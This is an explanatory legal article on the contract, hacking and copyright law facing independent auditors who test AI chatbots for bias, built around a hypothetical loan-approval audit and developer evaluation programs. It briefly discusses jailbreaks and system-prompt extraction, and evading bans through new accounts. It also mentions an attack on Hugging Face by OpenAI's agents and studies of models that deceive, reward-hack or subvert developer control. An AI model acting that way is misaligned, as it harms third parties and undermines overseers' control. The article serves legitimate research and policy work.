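SpaceXSI's policy is riskier. It prohibits "adversarial prompting" without defining it, so a developer could apply that label to any prompt designed to expose a fault. It also prohibits "fabricating" documents, records and identities. An invented loan application fits that wording, although the clause appears in a list of abuses such as fraud and phishing, so it is presumably about deceiving people.

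The team could also breach a provider's terms while scoring the answers. Suppose it trains a small classifier on a few thousand of them to sort approvals from refusals. OpenAI would have little reason to object, because the classifier doesn't compete with its products, and an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* expressly allowed classifiers that customers kept to themselves. Anthropic's policy covers training any AI model, so the team would need permission. It could avoid the problem by having the chatbot answer "approve" or "deny" and counting how often it gives each answer.

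Serious breaches become likely during follow-up work. If the team finds a gap, it may try to make the chatbot reveal its instructions about lending, which Anthropic and SpaceXSI both forbid as prompt injection. If the team opens extra accounts to get around a rate limit, it also breaks OpenAI's rules.

### Clauses against publishing results

Some software companies have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests. Until recently, xAI went further and restricted the testing itself. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, dated May 12, prohibited using any tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services", which would have ruled out the loan audit.

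The version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) that replaced it by October 27 has no such ban in its general restrictions. It does treat "performance information relating to the Services" as SpaceXSI's confidential information, which the customer must keep secret until five years after the contract ends. But the customer owns the model's answers. Read literally, the contract would let the team publish all 19,600 answers but not the two approval rates it calculated from them.

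The team would have a reasonable defense, because the contract defines confidential information as something one party discloses to the other, and SpaceXSI never disclosed the gap to anyone. The team would have to make that argument in Wichita County, Texas, because the contract requires all disputes to be heard there. People who use Grok inside the social network X are covered by X's terms instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, said those terms "will stifle independent research", according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

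OpenAI's terms are more favorable to researchers but not entirely consistent. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API, including work on "safety or bias problems", though it may take action over publications about security or misuse. Yet its API agreement forbids customers to put OpenAI's name on their websites without written permission. The clause, headed "No Publicity", is probably meant for companies that advertise their relationship with OpenAI, but its wording would also cover an audit report.

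Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms", which an accurate report of discrimination would do. The list of restrictions for API customers doesn't include this clause, which is another reason for the team to use the API.

### How developers enforce their terms

Enforcement usually begins with monitoring. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team for this, and SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) allow automated analysis of conversations and review by employees. An unusual pattern of requests can trigger enforcement, because Anthropic reserves the right to act on suspicion alone.

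The developer may then ask questions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require API customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. If the audit team answers honestly, the developer learns that an audit is under way, and the team loses the element of surprise. Giving a false answer could breach the contract and make it look as though the team gained access through misrepresentation.

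A developer can then warn users, slow their connection or suspend them, and it doesn't have to take these steps in order. SpaceXSI can block particular prompts from business customers without notice. It normally gives them at least two business days to fix a problem before suspending them, but not if they repeatedly commit serious violations or pose an urgent security risk. Consumers get no such grace period. OpenAI promises API customers only "reasonable efforts" to notify them first. All three companies accept appeals.

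A suspended customer can also lose money and data. SpaceXSI keeps charging fees during a suspension, has no general duty to preserve the customer's data, and keeps unused credits if it terminates the contract for a breach. Anthropic accepts no liability for data lost in a suspension. An auditor should save every answer locally as it arrives.

A suspension halfway through the loan audit would make it much less likely to detect the two-point gap, even if the team had saved every answer. With half of the planned prompts, the chance of detection falls from 80% to about 51%, assuming the script alternated between the two groups of names. If the script sent all of one group first, the team would have nothing to compare. The team also couldn't reliably complete the audit months later, because the developer may have changed the model.

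The best-known ban is that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist who showed in late 2023 that Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from famous movies. According to *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, a 2024 IEEE Spectrum article by Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Midjourney banned him without refunding his subscription after he reported his first results. He opened another account, reported more results and lost that one too. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban.

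Midjourney could say that Southen was generating infringing images. This is true in a sense, because the images were his evidence, and nobody can show that a model copies films without making it copy some. His second account would be a separate violation under Anthropic's current policy, which forbids using a different account to get around a ban.

### What has changed since 2024

Southen's case helped prompt researchers to study these policies. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. They found that terms written to stop misuse also discouraged good-faith testing, and that some researchers feared suspension or a lawsuit if they published. Several developers ran access programs for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues judged these a poor substitute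 for independent access, since a company that picks its testers can favor friendly ones. They proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers.

The rules have since become clearer but not much more permissive. In January 2025 xAI allowed outsiders to test its safeguards if they had its "official blessing", and it now requires written consent. Vetted Anthropic customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can get looser safeguards through special programs, but the company's policy lists no equivalent for people who test for discrimination. Anthropic invites users to report biased outputs by email, which is useful for a single bad answer but doesn't authorize an audit.

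OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants API credits. OpenAI reviews applications once every three months, and credits arrive four to six weeks after a decision. Participants remain bound by the usage policies. The program's page includes a passage for safety researchers who have received a warning or lost access, so OpenAI evidently expects its enforcement to affect some of them.

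### Lawsuits, damages and crimes

Developers rarely go beyond suspending accounts. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) write that users regularly violate these terms, yet they found no model developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce them. They doubt that many of the terms are enforceable, partly because copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's weights or outputs, so the developer may have little to license. OpenEvidence has since brought contract claims over its medical chatbot, but against competitors, and it settled before any final ruling.

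For an API customer, the likely damages depend heavily on which developer sues. Anthropic's commercial terms generally limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If the loan team had spent $300 in that period, it would owe at most $300 in damages for a breach, although it might also have to cover third-party claims. OpenAI has a similar cap, with an exception for willful misconduct. SpaceXSI's cap doesn't apply when a customer breaches the acceptable use policy, so the team could face a much larger claim for the same script.

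A breach of contract is a civil matter and not in itself a crime. The developer can close the account, sue for its losses or seek an injunction. To convict the team, a prosecutor would have to prove that it violated a criminal statute, such as one against fraud or unauthorized access to computers. Courts have reached different results on whether breaking a website's terms can also violate those statutes, depending on the facts and the law involved.

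### How defenses against distillation affect audits

The developers' strongest argument for strict terms is the threat of distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train a copy. The threat is more serious because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The US government shares this concern. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

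Auditors can accept all of that and still object to how the defenses work. The accounts in the distillation campaign that Anthropic described averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, and the loan team would send 29 times as many from a single account. A filter that flags accounts by volume would therefore catch the auditor before it caught a distiller who keeps each account's volume low.

Developers can reply that an exemption for auditors would attract distillers posing as auditors. Identity checks make that harder, but through them the developer also learns who is testing its model.

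Rate limits are a simpler problem. If a chatbot plan allowed 100 messages a day, the loan audit would take 196 days. Splitting the work among several accounts would be faster, but it would look more like the campaign Anthropic described.

When the model's reasoning is hidden, as discussed earlier, the team loses a possible explanation for a refusal. Some APIs also withhold the model's probabilities for the next word, which makes the gap harder to measure. With those probabilities, the team could see that the chatbot was 55% likely to approve one application and 51% likely to approve another, rather than seeing only that it approved both.

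The sample-size formula shows how much that matters. For yes-or-no answers near 50%, the variance in each group is about 0.25. Suppose that the underlying approval probabilities vary from one application to the next with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a variance of only 0.04. Then:

$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2 \times (0.04+0.04)}{(0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

The team would need about 1,570 prompts per group instead of 9,806, few enough to attract much less attention. This works only if the model answers immediately, because when it reasons first, the probability of the final word mostly reflects what it has already written.

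### Answers that a developer weakens in secret

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a defense that users couldn't see. According to the system card, the technical document published with the model, Fable would still answer requests related to building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure, but Anthropic would make those answers less effective. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card's description of the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations.

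Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), and argued that it would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. But researchers outside the big labs are a tiny share of users, so even that small percentage could include much of their work. According to The Next Web (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model was degrading its work on running models efficiently. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile and a terrible look" in a post quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

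Within days, Anthropic apologized and kept the restrictions but made them visible. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden measures as a defense against distillation, but the system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), lists distillation among the categories where users could see the intervention. When Anthropic suspects distillation, it switches the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and shows a notice.

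The loan team's prompts have nothing to do with building language models, so the secret measure wouldn't have affected them. The visible measure might affect them if a classifier mislabeled the audit as distillation. Suppose it switched 30% of the prompts to an older model that had no name gap. The measured gap would shrink from 2 points to 1.4, and the team would need about twice as many prompts to detect it. If Anthropic had hidden the switch, the team would have published the 1.4-point gap, which is wrong for both models. Because the switch is visible, the team can analyze the older model's answers separately.

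Visible safeguards are easier to probe because people can see them respond, which is a drawback for the developer. WinBuzzer notes that false alarms may also rise while Anthropic improves its classifiers. For an auditor, a false alarm with a notice is still much better than an answer that someone has made worse without disclosing it.

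## Anti-scraping, hacking and circumvention laws

An auditor who breaks a developer's terms of service has breached a contract. The consequences are much worse if the conduct also violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Both carry criminal penalties, though section 1201's apply only to people who act willfully and for financial gain. Both statutes predate modern chatbots, and courts have mostly applied them to other kinds of automated access, such as scraping (automated collection of website data). Auditors therefore have to infer how the statutes apply to them from disputes about LinkedIn profiles, tweets and online shopping.

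### When access is "without authorization"

The broadest part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Practically any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, including a chatbot's servers. A company can also sue under the Act, but it usually must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

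For years, prosecutors argued that people exceeded their authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) whenever they broke a computer's rules of use. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that his department let him use only for police work. The Court held six to three that he had not violated the Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, a person who may obtain information for some purposes doesn't break this law by obtaining it for another. In a passage quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a given part of a computer system.

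The Court did not settle what counts as a gate. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court didn't explain how a wrongdoer must get around one. A password is clearly a gate. If a ban on automated access in the terms of service is also a gate, much of the theory the Court rejected would apply again.

The most useful precedent for auditors is *Sandvig v. Barr*, brought by Christian Sandvig and other academics who wanted to test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender. The tests required giving the sites false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. Fearing prosecution, the researchers sued the US attorney general before they started, arguing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) violated their right to free speech. In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that merely breaking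 a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Because the planned research was therefore legal under that statute, Judge John Bates dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, still counts this as a win for the researchers.

The loan audit, with its invented applicants, is very similar to what Sandvig's group had planned. But a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and this one concerned only criminal liability under one statute. A website could still have sued the researchers for breach of contract.

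### Public pages, passwords and bans

Courts treat web pages that anyone can read differently from pages behind a login. hiQ Labs used public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and sold the predictions to their employers. In 2017 LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop and blocked its access. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the injunction again in April 2022.

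The court said that a person acts "without authorization" by circumventing a computer's "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", such as a password requirement (*Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2022). A public profile has no such rules. But the ruling was only preliminary, finding that hiQ had "raised at least serious questions" about whether its scraping was lawful even after LinkedIn revoked its access, according to Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* (2022). hiQ's own lawyers accept that scraping password-protected pages can still violate the Act (Farella Braun + Martel, *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed*).

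hiQ then lost on the contract. Later in 2022 the trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms through contractors who used fake profiles to view pages. According to LexBlog, the court left open whether LinkedIn could enforce its ban on scraping, because of LinkedIn's own conduct. The companies settled that December. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. So the case that scrapers cite as their great victory ended with the scraper paying.

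A ban has more legal force when the content is behind a login. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and Facebook users gave it their passwords. Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop, but it continued. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that access after the letter violated the Act even though the users had consented, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. This case is the biggest problem for an auditor who opens a new account after a suspension.

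The Ninth Circuit narrowed that precedent in August 2026, in a case about AI agents. Amazon had sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. On March 9, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

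The appeals court threw out that order on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court reached the same result under California's broader hacking law, but it limited its decision to the facts before it and sent the case back to the trial court.

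This helps auditors who write software for other people to run, but not the loan team, which runs its own script. A nonprofit could distribute a browser extension that volunteers use to test a chatbot from their own accounts, and argue that the volunteers, not the nonprofit, are gaining access. The volunteers would take on some risk, because the court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how much a software provider helps its users. Nobody has yet defined how much help would make the provider the one responsible.

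### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm.

A test for bias doesn't fit that definition easily. The loan chatbot has a security flaw if a prompt makes it reveal another customer's application, but not simply because it approves one group of names less often. Deception could fit either category. A hidden phrase that lets an outsider make the chatbot lie to customers looks like a vulnerability, but a habit of inventing reasons for its refusals looks like a product defect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*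 warns that existing protections may not cover tests for discrimination or inaccuracy, because these are not necessarily "security" or "safety" work. It also reports that the department was exploring how to protect people who disclose flaws in AI.

The loan team can make better use of another part of the 2022 announcement, which lists conduct that is not enough by itself to justify federal charges, including "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" and violating an access restriction in the terms of service. Researchers have long used such accounts to test for discrimination. A bias auditor whose only violation is of the terms of service can therefore rely on this passage without showing that bias is a security flaw.

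The policy only instructs federal prosecutors, and the Justice Department can change it. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* states that the policy does not affect civil liability, so a developer could still sue over a test that prosecutors had declined to charge.

### Section 1201 and digital locks

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to protect works such as films on DVD, which studios encrypt to make copying harder. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a user to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumventing the measure means decrypting the work or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure.

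A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a judge counted every prompt in the loan audit as a separate act, the total would be between $3.9 million and $49 million. Courts can reduce the award for someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law, but auditors still need to know whether the section applies to what they do.

Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to let researchers study bias in generative AI models. The security company HackerOne, the industry group Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported him and asked the Office to widen the exemption to "trustworthiness" research, which would include tests for discrimination and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote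 letters stressing the value of such research. Film and software groups objected that the request was too broad and that the real obstacle to the research was the developers' terms of service.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, agreed with the opponents about the terms of service and recommended refusing the exemption. But the reasoning in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) is surprisingly good for auditors. It found the research valuable and probably noninfringing, and concluded that section 1201 was unlikely to apply to it at all. The Register went through the barriers that researchers had described:

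- **Accounts.** A login does control access, so hacking one could violate section 1201. But most trial courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the user has no permission to use them. Opening a new account after a ban therefore falls outside the section.
- **Rate limits.** These tell users to wait, and do not require them to supply any information. A script that slows down when it reaches the limit is obeying it, and OpenAI's own documentation shows customers how to write one. Switching between internet addresses probably isn't circumvention either, although the Register had little evidence about it.
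- **Safeguards on the model.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training don't control access to a work, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through them. A "jailbreak" prompt, worded to get around the safeguards, goes through the same process as any other prompt.

The last point is the most open to challenge. The Register cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even without an attack. But courts have held that weak encryption still "effectively controls access" under section 1201, so a high failure rate alone shouldn't decide the matter. The stronger argument is that users are already interacting with the model when they encounter its safeguards. According to the Register, it isn't clear that people who use a chatbot over the internet access the model itself in the legal sense.

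The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these requests, agreed about new accounts and rate limits but supported the exemption. It disagreed about one kind of jailbreak, arguing that extracting a system prompt from a model trained not to reveal it circumvents a technological measure. Extracting system prompts is also the follow-up work that creates most of the loan team's trade secret risk.

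The agency also suggested reading the existing exemption for security research to cover at least some tests for bias, arguing that a biased output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. The Justice Department's policy uses the same phrase, so her reluctance is a reason not to read that policy as covering tests for bias either.

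Supporters of the exemption had little evidence that fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone's research. Researchers who tested jailbreaks on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, cut their work short because of suspensions and rate limits. Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen but, as far as the record showed, never threatened him with a section 1201 claim. The Register's demand for specific examples is hard to meet, though, because researchers rarely publish papers about projects they dropped on legal advice.

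She also worried that an exemption could imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The refusal took effect with the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the final rule of October 28, 2024.

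A refusal on these grounds protects auditors less than an exemption would. An auditor can quote the Register's reasoning in court, but a judge may disagree with it, particularly if the facts differ from those the Register considered. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that breaking encryption to test an AI system for anything other than security probably remains illegal.

For the next round, the Office sorted requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on October 28, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters' comments are due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030.

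### Lawsuits over scraping

Platforms have had mixed results suing scrapers, and some of their clearest defeats involve public data. In January 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled against Meta in its suit against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data. He held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Bright Data had accounts on both services, but Meta had no evidence that the company had used them for the scraping. Meta dropped the case the next month.

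X had sued Bright Data as well, and Judge William Alsup dismissed its complaint in May 2024. He found that X hadn't adequately alleged that the scraping impaired its servers. He also held that X couldn't use state law to create its own private version of copyright over posts whose copyright belongs to its users. A similar argument might work against an AI developer that tries to control copying of its model's answers, particularly if its terms give the answers to the customer. Developers could reply that they are protecting a service that is expensive to run, and each answer does use computing power.

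X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, is closer to a dispute over an audit. The nonprofit had scraped tweets for reports criticizing X and used another organization's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a social media analytics company. X claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute says in *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* that it had argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to recover for harm to their reputation.

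The hacking claim in that case failed because *Van Buren* described loss under the Act in terms of technological harm, such as damaged data, and the loss X alleged was mainly the time its staff spent investigating. In a similar ruling in January 2025, a federal judge in Delaware overturned a jury's verdict for the airline Ryanair against Booking.com because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in qualifying losses.

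This requirement gives the loan team a good defense. If each answer costs the developer one cent, the whole audit costs it $196, and the team pays for its API use. The developer would have to add the cost of its investigation to reach $5,000, and Breyer's decision suggests a court might not count that cost.

Platforms have since turned to section 1201, which does not require a minimum loss. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, including SerpApi. It alleged that the scrapers had evaded Google's defenses to collect Reddit posts from search results. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 over SearchGuard, a system that tries to tell human visitors from bots. Reddit and Google both argue that a bot detector controls access to the copyrighted text and pictures behind it.

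Earlier rulings differ on whether the measures websites use to block traffic count as access controls. In 2007 a federal judge in California found that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, probably did. In 2016 a judge in Indiana rejected a claim by the discount site CouponCabin, which had blocked traffic from certain internet providers. Anyone could still reach the site through a different provider, so the blocks didn't effectively control access.

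If Google's theory succeeds, an auditor who disguises a script as a human visitor will face much larger potential liability. The theory would still be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a search engine. Search results display photographs and articles that other people own, whereas the loan audit collects short verdicts that the model generates and that copyright probably doesn't protect. The developer would have to point to another copyrighted work, such as the code of the chatbot's interface.

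### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law restricts auditors more. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offense to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Access is unauthorized if the person entitled to control it has not consented, even if no barrier was broken.

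A 1999 House of Lords decision shows how British law differs from *Van Buren*. An American Express employee could open any customer's account on the company's system, but the company had authorized her to open only the accounts assigned to her. The Lords held that opening the others could be an offense. A US court applying the gates-up-or-down test might well have reached the opposite result. A British prosecutor could argue that a developer consents to people typing questions but not to scripts submitting them, but would have to prove that the auditor knew the developer did not consent to scripts.

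The Act has no defense for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one for people who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. A defense with that scope would have the same gap as the US policy, because a difference in loan approvals is not a vulnerability in the usual sense.

### The loan audit under each statute

Some chatbots answer questions without an account, so the loan team may be able to test either logged out or logged in. The table covers the case where the team sends only its 19,600 loan applications and doesn't try to extract hidden instructions.

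| Statute | Logged out | Logged in | Logged in again after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Low risk, because there is no password to get around | Low risk if the team only breaks the terms | Serious risk under *Power Ventures* |
| Section 1201 | Low risk, unless the script defeats a bot detector | Low risk with valid credentials | Low risk with valid credentials |
| Computer Misuse Act (UK) | Unclear if the developer forbids scripts | Higher risk if the team has accepted terms that forbid scripts | High risk, because the team knows the developer has refused consent |

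Logged-out testing looks safer under US hacking law, and *Meta v. Bright Data* suggests the developer may also have a weaker contract claim. But developers have more reason to use bot detectors on a free service that requires no account. If the team must solve puzzles automatically or rotate internet addresses to finish its 19,600 prompts, it loses some of that legal advantage and faces the uncertainty about section 1201. An API key avoids this problem because the developer issues it for automated use.

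The two US statutes treat a ban differently. Suppose the developer suspends the team halfway through the test and tells it to stay away, and a team member signs up again with a different email address. In the Copyright Office's view, that person has not circumvented anything. Under *Power Ventures*, the same login could be access without authorization, and the warning would help show that the team knew it was unauthorized. The team would be safer appealing the suspension, or continuing on a service that has not banned it and whose operator permits the test, such as a cloud provider that hosts the same model.

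## Confidentiality and publication rights in audits the developer invites

When a developer invites the loan team to run an audit, the team avoids most of the legal risks of testing on its own. The developer has authorized the access, so a hacking claim makes little sense, and the developer can exempt the team's script from its filters. In exchange, the team signs a contract that limits what it can see and publish.

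In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). After details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

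The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This pledge is weaker than Altman's because a developer can partner with an auditor and still decide everything the auditor sees.

The two chief executives were talking about embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work on the developer's premises and in its systems. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded team can look at training records, unfinished versions of the model and how the developer's own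 staff use it, which are among the things developers most want to keep from rivals.

### The dispute over who controls the report

Reuters reported on October 13, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought "significant control" over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take them to a rival. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

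*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic and OpenAI each disputed only part of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that it did not apply to all of its work, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their findings and what they publish. It reserves the right to vet and approve reports by firms new to its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose large cuts.

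Anthropic's right to sign off on reports by new firms is much stronger than a right to remove secrets, because it lets Anthropic stop a report from being published. This is hard to reconcile with publishing "without editorial control". Anthropic is right that a newcomer may misread its data, but it could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without the power to block publication.

A narrower right to remove only secrets can still seriously weaken a published audit. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If the loan team traced the name gap to how the developer collects human ratings of its model's answers, it would have to describe that process to explain the gap, and a rival could learn from the description.

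### From scope to publication

The contract for an invited audit usually starts with the audit's scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the audit around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or falsify. For the loan team, the claim might be that changing an applicant's name doesn't change the chatbot's advice. The wording matters a lot, because a claim that the chatbot "passed our bias tests" could be true of a biased chatbot if the tests were weak.

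Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also review and approve each embedded staff member, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are sensible grounds, though a developer could stretch "confidentiality" to exclude a researcher who has criticized it in public. The ban on working at two developers at once, if adopted, would also make it harder for one person to compare them, though an evaluation group could get around that by sending different people to each.

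The evaluators work on the developer's machines. OpenAI supplies Transluce with devices, a temporary workspace and the computing power for its tests. This makes it harder to take copies of files away. The developer could also see which files the evaluators open and which questions they pursue, so the audit loses most of the surprise that makes uninvited audits useful.

The developer reads the draft before the public does and asks for redactions. It may also want time to act on the findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is clearly right for a flaw that criminals could exploit. The case is weaker for the name gap, because nobody can use it to attack the chatbot and applicants lose out during the delay. If a million applicants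 from the disfavored group used the chatbot each year, they would lose about 4,900 approvals during a 90-day wait.

Paying for an audit gives the developer another kind of influence. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, also refuses funding from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model use. Even when a developer doesn't pay for an audit, it can decline to invite the auditor back if it dislikes the report.

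### The OpenAI pilots

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's vow.

Apollo and Transluce have both published their terms. Transluce is studying how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to get a high score. Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control over them or their successors.

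| Clause | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks, from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| What OpenAI can redact | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Extra limit on publishing | No results on internal-only models | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
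| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than the redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, including its raw reasoning. If that model deceives people more often than the released ones, Transluce can tell OpenAI but not the public. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep an unreleased product secret, but the Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do harm outside the company while the company is still testing it.

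Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go beyond OpenAI's managers to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. This is better than letting the team under review decide, but the committee still belongs to the foundation connected with the company and does not have to report to the public on what it reads.

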